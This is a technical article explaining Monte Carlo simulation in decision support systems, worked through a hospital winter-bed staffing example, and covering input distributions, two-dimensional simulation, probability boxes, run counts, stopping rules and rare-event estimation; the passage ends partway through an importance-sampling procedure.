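# Monte Carlo simulation in decision support systems: how it combines scenarios, and what it can and cannot show

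## What does a Monte Carlo simulation of a decision compute?

A decision support system is software that runs a model of a situation so that people can compare options. Monte Carlo simulation is one way to run such a model when its inputs are uncertain. The computer runs the model thousands of times, each time with input values drawn at random from probability distributions. Together, the results show how widely the outcome of each option could vary and how often it would pass a limit that matters to the people deciding.

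*Dealing with uncertainty in Decision Support Systems* (Dias, Antunes and Rios Insua, 2012) reviews 83 papers from 2000 to 2011 on working systems and prototypes that handle uncertainty explicitly and leave the decision to a person. It lists Monte Carlo methods in eleven of them, including systems for managing the Dutch Meuse, appraising large transport projects, and choosing a technology for disposing of surplus weapons-grade plutonium. Many of the other systems use fuzzy logic, which gives vague statements such as "the cost is high" a degree of truth between 0 and 1, but probability was still the most common approach. Under the definition the review adopts, a decision support system should help people explore what their own judgements imply, which is also a fair description of what a Monte Carlo simulation does.

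### Options, scenarios and runs

Suppose a hospital must decide in autumn how many beds to staff through the winter. If it admits A patients a day and they stay L days on average, it needs D = A × L beds. For example, 40 admissions a day and six-day stays require 240 beds. If the hospital staffs b beds, the shortage is the larger of zero and D − b.

The number of beds is the option, the thing the decision-maker can choose. Admissions and length of stay are inputs, which the hospital does not control. Every model in a decision support system has this shape:

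result = f(option, inputs)

Here f stands for the whole calculation, whether one multiplication or a flood model that takes an hour to compute. A run is one evaluation of f with one set of input values.

A scenario is a set of assumptions about things outside the decision-maker's control, such as "a severe influenza wave brings 50 admissions a day and stays remain at six days". Running the model under one such set is a what-if analysis. In this scenario the hospital needs 300 beds, so 260 would leave it 40 short. This is useful, but without a probability for the scenario, the hospital still does not know whether to prepare for that wave or regard it as remote. Adding an optimistic and a pessimistic case does not help much. Engelhard and Anderson (1983) complained in *A Method of Assessing Risk in Forestry Investments* that their own profession's high and low estimates give a range of possible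 returns but no indication of which return is most likely.

Monte Carlo simulation needs an input distribution for each uncertain input, which gives the probabilities of its possible values. For the hospital, let A follow a lognormal distribution (its logarithm follows the normal bell curve) with median 40 and a standard deviation of 0.20 on the log scale, so that about two thirds of days have between 33 and 49 admissions. Let L also be lognormal, with median 6 days and log standard deviation 0.15, so that about two thirds of its values fall between 5.2 and 7.0 days. The two inputs are independent, so knowing that a day is busy gives no information about how long patients stay.

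These choices make the example simple enough to solve exactly. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so D is lognormal too. Its median is 40 × 6 = 240 beds. The variances of the logarithms add to 0.20² + 0.15² = 0.0625, so the standard deviation of ln D is 0.25. The mean of D is 240 × e^(0.0625/2) = 247.6 beds, a little above the median because a lognormal distribution has a long tail on the high side. The probability that demand exceeds a given number of beds, called the exceedance probability, is 37% for 260 beds, 19% for 300 and 8.2% for 340.

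### The procedure

Few real models allow such a calculation. If the hospital added ward closures, weekend discharges and transfers from a neighbouring hospital to its model, nobody could write down the distribution of D, though a computer could still work out D for any one set of input values.

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam met the same obstacle in a card game. He recalled playing solitaire while convalescing in 1946 and trying to calculate the chance that a Canfield layout would come out (quoted in Eckhardt 1987). After much work with combinatorics, he wondered whether it might be more practical to lay out a hundred games and count the successes. Ulam took the idea to John von Neumann, who in March 1947 outlined how an electronic computer could follow individual neutrons through fissionable material in this way. Nicholas Metropolis, a colleague at Los Alamos, suggested the name, partly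 because Ulam had an uncle who borrowed money from relatives to go to Monte Carlo. In *The Beginning of the Monte Carlo Method*, Metropolis (1987) adds that Enrico Fermi had used the same technique in Rome in the early 1930s, with a small mechanical adding machine, but never published it. In 1964 the management consultant David Hertz argued in the *Harvard Business Review* for using probability distributions in investment decisions, and the operations research society INFORMS credits him with introducing Monte Carlo simulation to risk analysis.

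*Evaluation of measurement data* (OIML, 2008), a guide by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology known as JCGM 101, carefully describes the procedure for laboratory measurements, where it is used to evaluate uncertainty. The same mathematics applies to decisions. The model is Y = f(X), where X stands for all the inputs together and Y is the output. In a decision, the output also depends on the option chosen, so the analyst repeats the procedure for each option under comparison.

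Before any sampling, the analyst has to define the result of interest, identify the inputs, build the model and assign the distributions. The committee calls this stage formulation and leaves it to the judgement of the specialist. The rest is arithmetic:

1. Choose the number of runs, M.
2. Draw M sets of input values from the input distributions. For the hospital, each set is one value of A and one of L.
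3. Evaluate the model once for each set, which gives M results.
4. Sort the results from smallest to largest.
5. Summarise them by their average, their standard deviation and an interval that holds a stated share of them.

To draw a value of A, the computer generates a random number z from the standard normal distribution and takes 40 × e^(0.20z). It does the same for L with 6 and 0.15. Five runs with 260 beds might look like this (the values are made up for illustration):

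| Run | Admissions per day | Stay in days | Beds needed | Shortage | Empty beds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 6.5 | 234.0 | 0 | 26.0 |
| 2 | 47 | 6.1 | 286.7 | 26.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 41 | 5.2 | 213.2 | 0 | 46.8 |
| 4 | 52 | 6.8 | 353.6 | 93.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 33 | 5.9 | 194.7 | 0 | 65.3 |
| Average | 41.8 | 6.1 | 256.4 | 24.1 | 27.6 |

The spread of results over all the runs is the output distribution. To estimate the probability that a result stays at or below some value, the analyst counts the runs where it does and divides by M. Here the hospital needs no more than 260 beds in three of the five runs, so the estimated probability of needing more is 2/5, or 40%, compared with the exact 37%. The analyst can also sort the results to find intervals. With 10,000 runs, the 250th and 9,750th values enclose the middle 95% of the results. For the hospital's demand, that interval would be close to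 the exact one, 147 to 392 beds.

The committee's intervals require a distribution that rises without jumps. Bed demand meets this condition, but the shortage does not, because it is exactly zero in 63% of runs. The shortage's average and exceedance probabilities therefore describe it better than an interval would.

Once the analyst has fixed the model and the input distributions, they mathematically determine a single correct output distribution. Random sampling is a way to approximate that distribution when no formula is available. The random numbers sometimes represent chance events, as in von Neumann's simulation of neutrons scattering or splitting nuclei, but the method also applies when nothing in the physical situation is random.

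### Why average inputs give the wrong answer

A simpler method would be to run the model once with the average of each input. The average number of admissions is 40.8 and the average stay is 6.07 days, so the hospital would need 247.6 beds. With 260 beds, it appears to have about 12 to spare, and the single run gives a shortage of zero.

The average shortage over the output distribution is 19.5 beds, whereas the plan based on averages showed 12.4 spare beds. Both figures are correct. They differ because a bed that is empty on Monday is of no use to a patient who arrives on Thursday, so a day with spare beds adds zero to the average shortage. On the 37% of days when demand passes 260, the hospital is short by 52 beds on average, and 37% of 52 is about 19.5. Over all days, the hospital also has 31.9 empty beds on average. In the plan based on averages, the empty beds cancel the missing ones,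 which leaves 31.9 − 19.5 = 12.4 spare beds.

The five runs in the table already have this property. Their average demand is 256.4, below capacity, and their average shortage is 24.1.

Sam Savage coined the name "flaw of averages" in 2000 for errors of this kind. *Flaw of Averages Trilogy*, a set of demonstration models built on the idea, includes a similar example of a shop that orders enough stock for average demand. The shop makes less profit on average than it would if demand always equaled the average, because it gains nothing extra on days when customers want more than it ordered. The models also include a project that finishes only when its last task does. On average, it finishes later than the average task durations suggest, because one late task delays the project and an early one may not speed it up.

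A single run at the average inputs gives the average result if f is a straight-line function of its inputs, but usually not if f bends. For any function that bends upwards, such as the bed shortage, which is zero up to 260 and climbs after that, the average result is at least as large as the result at the average inputs (Jensen's inequality). The shop's profit bends the other way, so its average is lower than the profit at the average inputs. In a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the speaker points to capacity that grows in steps as a reason why real systems are almost never linear, and concludes that calculations from an average or most likely value give the wrong answer. This warning is sound but slightly too strong. The hospital's demand, A × L, is not linear either, but multiplying the two averages gives exactly the right average demand because the inputs are independent. The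 error arises only when the shortage is calculated from the demand.

Planners often use the most likely value of each input instead of the average, which can also produce a misleading forecast. Engelhard and Anderson applied Hertz's method to a hypothetical slash pine plantation on the US Gulf coast, to be harvested after 30 years. They set distributions for planting costs, site preparation, yearly management, timber volume and timber price, partly in consultation with experienced forest managers. Their first run drew costs with a present value of $131.39 an acre and a harvest worth $787.20, a return of a little over 6% a year. They repeated this 10,000 times. A conventional calculation from the most likely values forecast a return of 5.1%, but only 42.7% of the runs reached or exceeded that, and the median return was 4.9%.

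Part of that gap probably comes from setbacks that a most-likely calculation leaves out. Engelhard and Anderson assumed a 28% chance of having to replant and a 5% chance of losing the plantation altogether. The conventional forecast includes neither, because neither is the most likely outcome, but both lower the expected return. Even among plantations that survive, the chance of reaching 5.1% is only about 45%.

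They also offer a shorter argument against single forecasts, but it overstates the case. If six factors determine an outcome and each estimate has a 60% chance of being right, they argue, the forecast will come true only 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, of the time. This calculation treats the six factors as independent. It also counts the forecast as wrong whenever any estimate is wrong, although a higher cost and a higher price can leave the return about the same. The simulation is better evidence because it lets errors offset one another where the model's assumptions imply they would.

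### Three kinds of uncertainty

An output distribution of beds or returns can be wide for different reasons, and people commonly call all of them "uncertainty."

Variability consists of real differences between cases or days. The hospital admits more patients on some days than on others, and it would do so even if its managers knew the pattern perfectly. Lack of knowledge is uncertainty about a fixed fact, and more evidence could reduce that uncertainty. Dias and colleagues give an example of each. The number of faulty items varies from one production batch to the next, while the quantity of oil in a well is a fixed amount that nobody has measured exactly.

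The distinction changes what the 37% means. If the whole spread in A and L is day-to-day variability, the hospital will need more than 260 beds on about 34 days of a 90-day winter, and it can be nearly certain that such days will come. If instead demand is steady within a winter and the spread describes ignorance about its level, there is a 37% chance that the hospital will be short every day until spring and a 63% chance that it will never be short. The average shortage is 19.5 beds in both cases, but the sensible response differs. Agency nurses on call would suit the first hospital, whereas the second would gain a great deal from watching the first weeks of admissions before committing itself. Most real inputs combine variability and ignorance.

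The distributions in the OIML guide do not separate the two kinds of spread. The guide treats an input distribution as a description of what someone knows about a quantity, a degree of belief based on data and professional judgement, and not as a record of frequencies. Whether a probability distribution can represent ignorance at all is disputed, but the simulation accepts both kinds of spread in the same form, and one cannot tell from the 37% which kind went in.

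Sampling error comes from using a finite number of runs, not from anything about the hospital. A second analyst who repeats the simulation with fresh random numbers will get a slightly different percentage, and the typical difference is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. In the bed example the exact probability is 37.4%, so any departure from that figure is sampling error. In most applications the exact figure is unknown, so the analyst has to estimate the error from the runs.

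More runs reduce sampling error but not the other two errors. If the true median stay is 6.6 days instead of the hospital's estimate of 6, median demand is 264 beds and the probability of needing more than 260 is 52%. A million runs with the wrong median would still give 37%, with very little sampling error. Displaying that result to two decimal places can make it look more accurate than it is.

Every output probability is therefore conditional. The 37% probability that demand exceeds 260 beds assumes that demand equals admissions times length of stay, that the two inputs have the stated distributions, and that they are independent. Engelhard and Anderson acknowledged this limit, writing that the method can show a decision-maker "the logical conclusion of a peculiar set of expectations". They could not sample future timber prices, so they used the decision-maker's best guesses, which made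 the resulting distribution of returns just as subjective. They also thought that their generalised regional data exaggerated the risk for an individual firm, which could, for instance, cut its planting losses by grading seedlings and handling them properly.

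## Where do the input distributions come from, and can they express ignorance?

The hospital's 37% follows from two lognormal distributions, which a real hospital would have to work out for itself. Analysts take input distributions from data, from expert judgement, or from a rule that turns a little information into a full distribution. Many models need all three, since few organisations have good records for every input.

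### Data, judgement and rules

Suppose the hospital has daily admission counts for the past ten winters. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes ways to use such records in its *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997). The analyst can fit a standard curve, such as the lognormal, or use the recorded values directly, for instance by drawing past days at random. Drawing from the records never produces a day busier than the busiest one recorded. A fitted curve can, but it smooths out irregularities that may be real. The EPA found no consensus on which approach is better.

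A fitted curve is easier to defend when there is a reason for its shape. For example, multiplying many separate factors together tends to produce a lognormal distribution. Statistical tests of fit are of limited help. With few data they detect only gross misfits, and with a great many they reject curves that are only trivially wrong. The EPA regards it as a mistake to run such tests on a long list of curves, pick the one that scores best and then report that the test did not reject it. Data are also usually sparsest at the extremes, and estimating how often the hospital will need more than 340 beds depends on the extremes.

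Records can also describe the wrong thing. Arsenic readings from the air near smelters will almost certainly overstate average exposure across the United States, and admission counts from before a neighbouring emergency department closed would understate next winter's admissions. The ten winters also provide only ten examples of how one winter differs from another, although their roughly 900 days are plenty for learning how days differ within a winter.

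Where records are thin, analysts turn to experts. In *Uncertain Judgements*, the statistician Anthony O'Hagan and his colleagues call this elicitation, which means extracting what an expert knows about an unknown quantity and expressing it as a probability distribution. They argue that expert knowledge is essentially the only good source for the safety of nuclear installations or the risk of terrorist attacks. People are prone to systematic errors when they judge probabilities, so O'Hagan advises following a recognised protocol, such as SHELF, that aims to reduce them.

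Even a careful expert can answer only a handful of questions. Suppose the head nurse puts the median at 40 admissions a day, with a quarter of days below 35 and a quarter above 46. The lognormal distribution in the bed example matches those answers almost exactly and puts 2.1% of days above 60 admissions. A log-Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, can match them equally well but puts 6.2% of days above 60. Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) criticise the usual practice of fitting a convenient family of curves because it forces the expert's beliefs into the family's shape and ignores other distributions that would fit the same answers.

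The best-known rule is the principle of maximum entropy, which goes back to the physicist Edwin Jaynes. Among all the distributions that agree with the available information, the analyst picks the one with the largest entropy. The entropy of a distribution with density g is −∫ g(x) ln g(x) dx, which is larger when the probability is spread more evenly. If the analyst knows only a mean and a standard deviation, the result is a normal distribution. A lower limit and a mean give an exponential distribution, and a lower and an upper limit give a uniform distribution, which assigns equal probability to equal parts of the range. The OIML guide treats the principle as particularly useful for quantities that nobody has measured directly. The EPA accepts uniform and triangular distributions for rough screening, but notes that using them in the absence of data is controversial.

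One reason for the controversy is that the probabilities from a uniform distribution depend on how the analyst describes the quantity. Suppose the hospital knows only that the average stay will be between 5 and 8 days. A uniform distribution over that range gives a 50% chance that it will exceed 6.5 days. The hospital could instead have recorded the share of patients who leave each day, which is one divided by the stay and lies between 1/8 and 1/5. A uniform distribution over that range gives a 38% chance that the stay will exceed 6.5 days. The hospital has the same information in both cases, and no reason to prefer one description over the other.

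### What a bare range supports

The risk analyst Scott Ferson took the objection further in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do* (1996), which lists ten problems that ordinary Monte Carlo simulation gets wrong or cannot answer. Several concern dependence between inputs or uncertainty about the form of the model, and the two relevant here concern ranges.

In one problem, Ferson asked an email list of risk analysts what can be said about the product of A and B if all anyone knows is that A lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and B between 0.3 and 0.5. Multiplying the lower limits and then the upper limits shows that the product lies between 0.06 and 0.2. About two thirds of the 55 who replied gave that answer, and almost a third wanted a probabilistic method, mostly Monte Carlo simulation with uniform distributions for A and B.

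The simulation gives the same limits, but it also gives a distribution between them. With independent uniform inputs, about 70% of the products fall in the middle half of the range, and only 2.6% exceed 0.18. Nothing in the problem justifies this concentration in the middle, which comes entirely from assuming that the inputs are uniform and independent. The product might be 0.2 every time, if A is always 0.4 and B always 0.5.

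In the other problem, A lies between 0.2 and 0.3, while B has a known lognormal distribution with a median of 5 and a standard deviation about a fifth of its mean. Ferson's simulation gave a probability of about 15% that the product is below 1.0 (a direct calculation gives 17.5%). But if A is always 0.2, the product is below 1.0 whenever B is below 5, which is half the time. If A is always 0.3, it happens 2% of the time. Any probability from 2% to 50% fits what is known, and the simulated figure is the average of the probabilities for each value of A, with every value given equal weight. If an engineer read that figure as a failure rate, the true rate could be about three times as high.

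Bayesian statisticians would say that this misreads the 17.5%. They treat a probability as a degree of belief, as in the OIML guide, and a degree of belief need not be a frequency. O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) hold that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty. Someone who finds every value of A equally plausible should put the chance that the next product falls below 1.0 at 17.5%. If that judgement is sound, they would lose money on average by betting at other odds.

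O'Hagan and Oakley also doubted that such puzzles resemble anything an expert would say. They were writing about a set of challenge problems from a 2002 workshop in Albuquerque, but the point applies to Ferson's puzzles too. Someone who knows that a value lies between 0.2 and 0.4 almost always knows something more about it. In *Experimental Uncertainty Estimation and Statistics for Data Having Interval Uncertainty*, a 2007 report for Sandia National Laboratories, Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues thank O'Hagan for challenging them to explain where intervals come from. Their answer is mostly instruments and record-keeping, such as digital readouts, values sorted into coarse categories, and concentrations too low to detect. These examples are convincing for measurements, but they do less to show that a person with experience of the subject can give only a range.

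A more recent case shows what can go wrong when the two readings are confused. Satellite operators use tracking data to estimate how closely two objects will pass, and many compute a probability of collision. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) examined how this probability changes as tracking gets worse. Let R be the combined radius of the two objects and S the standard deviation of the error in their estimated separation, taken as equal in both directions. Even if the best estimate is a direct hit, the computed probability cannot exceed 1 − e^(−R²/2S²), which is 0.5% when S is ten times R. The analyst will therefore always be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, even when they are about to collide. S is commonly more than ten times R, because tracking errors usually run to hundreds of metres and satellites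 are only a few metres across.

Setting a low alarm threshold does not fully solve this. A NASA group treats any probability above 0.00044 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold would flag 91% of impending head-on collisions when S is ten times R, 65% when it is twenty times, and none beyond about 34 times. They also prove that any ordinary distribution for a fixed unknown has a similar defect, because some false statement about the unknown will almost always receive high confidence. The distribution gives little probability to a small enough interval around the true value, so it gives high probability to the false statement that the value lies outside that interval.

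This seems too strong as a general verdict on Bayesian probability, since most such statements interest no one. The 0.5% is not a bad bet either, because most badly tracked pairs of objects do miss each other. The theorem matters when the feared event covers only a small range of the possible outcomes, as a collision does. The hospital's shortage covers a wider range, because it includes every level of demand above the number of beds. When that limit is above the median demand, more uncertainty raises the computed probability of a shortage.

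The right reading depends on who has to rely on the number. The hospital's managers are making a one-time decision for themselves and bear the consequences, so they may reasonably act on their own degrees of belief. For the average shortage, they need only the single blended distribution. A regulator who tells residents that no more than 5% of them will exceed a safe dose is making a claim about frequencies, which an official's beliefs cannot support. Ferson accepted that most probability theorists had abandoned the frequency view, but he still wanted it for public health, where he thought working with analysts' beliefs would produce only "a formal calculation of suspicions". He did not object to using beliefs in a secondary what-if analysis, as long as the analyst labeled them.

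### Keeping lack of knowledge and variability apart

Analysts can avoid some of the confusion by simulating the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Two-dimensional (or second-order) Monte Carlo simulation does this with one loop inside another.

In the bed example, admissions had a log standard deviation of 0.20. Suppose that 0.16 of this is lack of knowledge about the general level of admissions this winter, and 0.12 is variability from day to day around that level. The squares add up (0.0256 + 0.0144 = 0.04), so the total has not changed. To keep things simple, all of the 0.15 for length of stay counts as day-to-day variability. The calculation then runs as follows:

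1. In the outer loop, draw one level of admissions for the winter, 40 × e^(0.16z), where z is a standard normal random number.
2. In the inner loop, hold that level fixed and simulate 1,000 days, with a new value of daily admissions and of length of stay for each.
3. Record the share of those days on which demand exceeds the number of beds.
4. Go back to step 1, and repeat until there are 1,000 shares.

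If the outer loop draws a level of 36 admissions a day, demand exceeds 340 beds on about 0.9% of days. If it draws 48, that happens on about 19% of days. The 1,000 shares together show how uncertain the frequency is. Exact values for three staffing levels are:

| Beds | Average chance of a shortage | Median chance | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | 37% | 34% | 4% to 83% |
| 300 | 19% | 12% | 0.6% to 58% |
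| 340 | 8.2% | 3.5% | about 0.1% to 33% |

The averages are necessarily the same as before. But with 340 beds, the 8.2% average overstates the shortage in a typical winter, because a few very busy winters pull it up to more than twice the median. In a 90-day winter, the median corresponds to about three days of shortage and the 95th percentile to about thirty.

The two loops also guard against redrawing a fixed unknown in every period, an easy error to make in any simulation that runs over time. In a 20-year forecast of investment returns, for example, the long-run average return might be uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The true average stays the same for all 20 years, so this uncertainty should contribute 1 point of standard deviation to the 20-year average. If the program draws a new value every year, high and low draws partly cancel, and the contribution shrinks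 to 1/√20, or 0.22 points. The forecast then understates the uncertainty from this input by a factor of more than four, and increasing the number of runs will not reveal the mistake.

The same mistake would make the hospital's simulated winters look alike. If the program redraws the 0.16 every day and the days are otherwise independent, nearly every simulated winter has between 2 and 13 days on which 340 beds are not enough. The simulation then produces almost no winters with thirty such days, which are the ones worth planning for.

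Averaging does sometimes shrink uncertainty legitimately, which is why the EPA warns that variability depends on the averaging time. Simon (1999), in *Two-Dimensional Monte Carlo Simulation and Beyond*, provides an example, along with a rare comparison of several methods on the same data. The site was Lake Hartwell, on the border of Georgia and South Carolina. A capacitor factory had released polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), which are toxic industrial chemicals, into a stream that feeds the lake, and visitors were eating the fish. The site came under Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up contaminated land and water. Simon had PCB measurements from 64 fish and a survey of 52 anglers, and estimated the extra lifetime risk of cancer. For the 95th percentile of anglers, or the nearest equivalent, the results were:

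| Method | Extra cancers per 10,000 people |
|---|---|
| Single calculation with cautious fixed inputs | 39 |
| Ordinary Monte Carlo | 27 |
| Two-dimensional, PCB concentration uncertain | 23 to 24 |
| Two-dimensional, amount of fish eaten uncertain | 18 to 33 |
| Meal-by-meal simulation with concentration changing over time | about 2 |

The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Concentration hardly matters, because each angler eats many different fish over the years, so high and low concentrations really do average out. The amount people eat is much less certain. Simon took the lower limit from national data on fish eaters in the south-east and the upper limit from a study of Native American subsistence fishing on the Columbia River. Some of the survey data also looked doubtful, including one angler's report of 1,200-gram meals.

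For the model in the last row, earlier modelling had suggested that clean sediment would bury the contamination, so that concentrations in fish would rise for three years and become negligible by year 20. Allowing for this cut the estimate roughly tenfold, a far larger change than separating the two kinds of uncertainty produced in the other models. A second loop cannot correct for something the model leaves out.

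### Probability boxes

Two-dimensional simulation only partly answers Ferson's objection, because it still needs an unsupported distribution for the unknown level of admissions, now in the outer loop instead of the inner one. A probability box doesn't need that distribution. It sets an upper and a lower bound on a cumulative distribution, the curve that gives the probability of a result at or below each value, and the true curve can lie anywhere between them.

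Suppose the hospital's managers will say only that this winter's general level of admissions lies between 32 and 50 a day, with the same day-to-day variability as before. Demand for beds rises with admissions, so the chance of needing more than 340 beds on a given day lies between 0.1% (at a level of 32) and 26% (at a level of 50). A uniform distribution from 32 to 50 would have given 7.5%, without showing how much that figure depended on the choice of distribution.

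Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya, in *Whereof one cannot speak*, show how to build boxes from other partial information. A reliable median fixes the curve at one point. Knowing the family of the distribution but only ranges for its parameters gives a fairly narrow box, and a small sample gives a wide one based on confidence limits. They then combine boxes by splitting each into slices, doing interval arithmetic on every pair of slices and sorting the results. If the model is right and each input box contains the true distribution, the output box is guaranteed to contain the true answer, which Monte Carlo simulation with guessed distributions cannot guarantee.

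The drawback is that the bounds are wide. In the example that Ferson and colleagues work through, a sum of four partly known quantities, they can only place the mean between 1.4 and 2.3. With very little information the bounds can be almost useless. If the hospital knows only that daily admissions stay between 20 and 80 and average 40.8, the chance of 60 or more on a given day could be as high as (40.8 − 20)/(60 − 20), or 52%. To reach that figure, the hospital would have to admit exactly 20 patients on some days and exactly 60 on all the others. Nobody who has worked there would take this seriously, and O'Hagan and Oakley's complaint is a strong one here. The remedy is to narrow the bounds by adding what people do know, for example that middling days are the most common.

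Wide bounds also cost money when someone acts on them. Suppose the hospital may run short of beds on no more than 5% of days. With the uniform distribution for this winter's level, about 356 beds satisfy this rule on average. Satisfying it at every level between 32 and 50 takes about 412. The managers have to decide whether that guarantee is worth 56 more staffed beds, a choice they would not see in a simulation based only on the uniform distribution.

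## How many runs are enough?

With the hospital's model and input distributions chosen, a finite number of runs can only approximate the exact output distribution. This error is easy to measure, unlike the error from a badly chosen input distribution, and the analyst can make it as small as computing time allows by adding runs.

### Standard errors

Suppose the results of single runs have standard deviation s. The variances of independent runs add, so the sum of n runs has variance ns². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves s²/n. Its square root, s/√n, is the standard error of the average, which is the standard deviation the averages would have if the analyst repeated the whole simulation many times.

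With 260 beds, the hospital's average shortage is 19.5 beds and the standard deviation of the shortage is 38, so 1,000 runs give a standard error of 1.2 beds. With many runs, the simulated average is close to normally distributed, and it falls within 1.96 standard errors of the exact average in about 95% of simulations. Estimating the average shortage to within half a bed with 95% confidence therefore takes (1.96 × 38/0.5)², or about 22,000 runs. In practice, the analyst also has to estimate the standard deviation from the same runs.

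An estimated probability is also an average, because each run counts as 1 if the result exceeds the limit and 0 if it does not. Each of these values has variance p(1 − p), where p is the probability, so the standard error over n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). The estimated 8.2% chance of needing more than 340 beds has a standard error of 0.87 percentage points with 1,000 runs and 0.087 with 100,000. Each additional correct digit requires a hundred times as many runs. Using evenly spread points can reduce the error faster than this, and using the same draws for every option reduces the error when comparing them.

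The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but in the two-loop simulation of winters, all the days in one winter share the same level of admissions. If the million runs (1,000 winters of 1,000 days each) were independent, the standard error of the 8.2% would be 0.027 points. In fact, the share of days on which 340 beds are too few varies between winters with a standard deviation of 11.6 points, so the standard error is about 11.6/√1,000, or 0.37 points. Simulating more days per winter would hardly reduce it.

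Percentiles need more runs than averages. With 10,000 runs, the number of results below the true 97.5th percentile has a mean of 9,750 and a standard deviation of 15.6, so the true percentile lies between the 9,719th and the 9,781st sorted results about 95% of the time. For the hospital's demand, those results are typically near 387 and 397 beds. The upper end of the 95% interval is therefore uncertain by about five beds either way, compared with 1.2 beds for the average. The uncertainty is larger because few runs land that far out, so the sorted values there are far apart.

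### When to stop

The OIML guide notes that a million runs can often be expected to give a 95% interval correct to one or two significant digits. No preset number is sure to suffice, however, because the number needed depends on the shape of the output distribution. The guide therefore includes a rule for adding runs in batches:

1. Decide how many digits of the output's standard deviation are meaningful, normally one or two. The tolerance is half a unit in the last of those digits. The hospital's demand has a standard deviation of 63 beds, so the tolerance is half a bed for two digits and five beds for one.
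2. Make a batch of 10,000 runs, and record the average, the standard deviation and the two ends of the interval.
3. Make another batch and record the same four results.
4. For each of the four, take the standard deviation of the batch values and divide it by the square root of the number of batches.
5. If twice that figure exceeds the tolerance for any of the four, go back to step 3. Otherwise stop, and calculate the final results from all the runs together.

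With a tolerance of half a bed, the estimate of the hospital's average demand would settle after about seven batches, but the upper end of the interval would need about 110 batches, or 1.1 million runs. With a tolerance of five beds, the rule would usually stop the simulation after two batches.

Stopping that early is risky, because two batches can agree by luck. Pantić, Burger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of Adaptive Monte Carlo Procedures Using Differential Pressure Measurement Model*, applied the rule 10,000 times to a model of a pressure measurement. The ends of the interval should have been within the tolerance in 95% of the simulations, but were in slightly less than 90%. About 7% of the simulations stopped after the second batch, and roughly five in six of those were outside the tolerance. Replacing the factor of 2 in step 5 with a value from the t-distribution, which is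 12.7 for two batches and falls towards 2 as batches accumulate, raised the success rate to about 97%. Wubbeler, Harris and colleagues (2010), in *A two-stage procedure for determining the number of trials*, had already found that simple sequential schemes may miss their target, and proposed a two-stage scheme in which a first set of runs determines how many more to make.

Many analysts watch the running average and stop when it no longer moves, which is less reliable than using the estimated standard error. Wu and Kawai (2025), in *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*, tested a running-average rule on a moderately skewed distribution, aiming to be within 10% of the true mean 95% of the time. It stopped after 129 runs on average and was within 10% only 74% of the time. A rule based on the estimated standard error took 431 runs and succeeded 96% of the time. The nth run moves the average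 by only about 1/n of the distance between that run's result and the average, so the average appears to settle whether or not it is near the true mean.

The standard error can also mislead when the output is very skewed. For a lognormal output with a log standard deviation of 2, eight times that of the hospital's demand, Wu and Kawai found that the same rule succeeded only about 84% of the time, even with a minimum of 1,000 runs. Much of the mean of such a distribution comes from rare, very large values, and a simulation that has not yet drawn one underestimates both the mean and its own error. A more cautious rule succeeded nearly every time but took 169,000 runs on average instead of 12,000.

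The EPA advises analysts to make more runs than they think necessary and to repeat the simulation with separate sequences of random numbers. This is good advice for a model that runs in a microsecond, but when each run of a flood model takes an hour, the analyst has to decide how much precision is worth the computing time.

### Rare events

When an event's probability p is small, the standard error of its estimate from n runs is about √(p/n), or 1/√(np) as a fraction of p. The relative error therefore depends on np, the expected number of times the event occurs in the simulation, rather than on n alone. A hundred expected occurrences give a relative standard error of about 10%. In the bed example, demand exceeds 608 beds on one day in 10,000, so estimating that probability to that precision takes about a million runs.

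*HOLMES* (2026), a paper on estimating circuit failure rates, also gives the figure of 100/p runs but claims 90% accuracy with 90% confidence. That confidence level is too high, because 100/p runs give a standard error of 10%, which puts the estimate within 10% of the truth only about 68% of the time. Wu and Kawai also found 68% when they simulated a 1-in-1,000 event until it had occurred 100 times. Reaching 90% confidence takes about 270/p runs, and 95% takes about 384/p.

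If the event never occurs in the runs, the formula fails because the estimated probability and its estimated standard error are both zero. An automatic stopping rule then treats the estimate as exact. An event with a probability of 1% has a 74% chance of not occurring in the first 30 runs, in which case the rule Wu and Kawai tested would stop there.

If an event never occurs in n runs, the analyst can still state an upper bound on its probability. If the probability is p, the chance of no occurrence in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so any larger probability would have produced at least one occurrence more than 95% of the time. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who report series of operations without complications, and said it was valid for more than 30 cases.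 With 10,000 runs of the bed model, there is a 37% chance of never seeing demand above 608. The analyst could then say only that the probability of such demand is probably below 0.03%.

The bound is a poor substitute for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe the newborn daughter of one of them, who was the first to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about one child in 250,000. Using the bound of 3/13,000 as the false positive rate gives a 1.8% chance that the child has it. Their estimate of 1/14,000, which combined the record with what experts knew about the test, gives 5.3%. The seemingly cautious bound made the disorder look about a third as likely as their estimate did. This problem is easier to avoid in a simulation than in medicine, because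 more runs are usually available.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing the inputs from a different distribution, the proposal, in which the rare event is common. It then corrects for the change. For demand above 608 beds, the steps are:

1. Find the most probable way for the event to happen. Measured on the log scale, the likeliest combination that reaches 608 beds is 72.5 admissions a day with stays of 8.4 days.
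2. Centre the proposal there. Admissions now have a median of 72.5 instead of 40 and stays a median of 8.4 instead of 6, with the same log standard deviations as before. Half of the runs now pass 608 beds.
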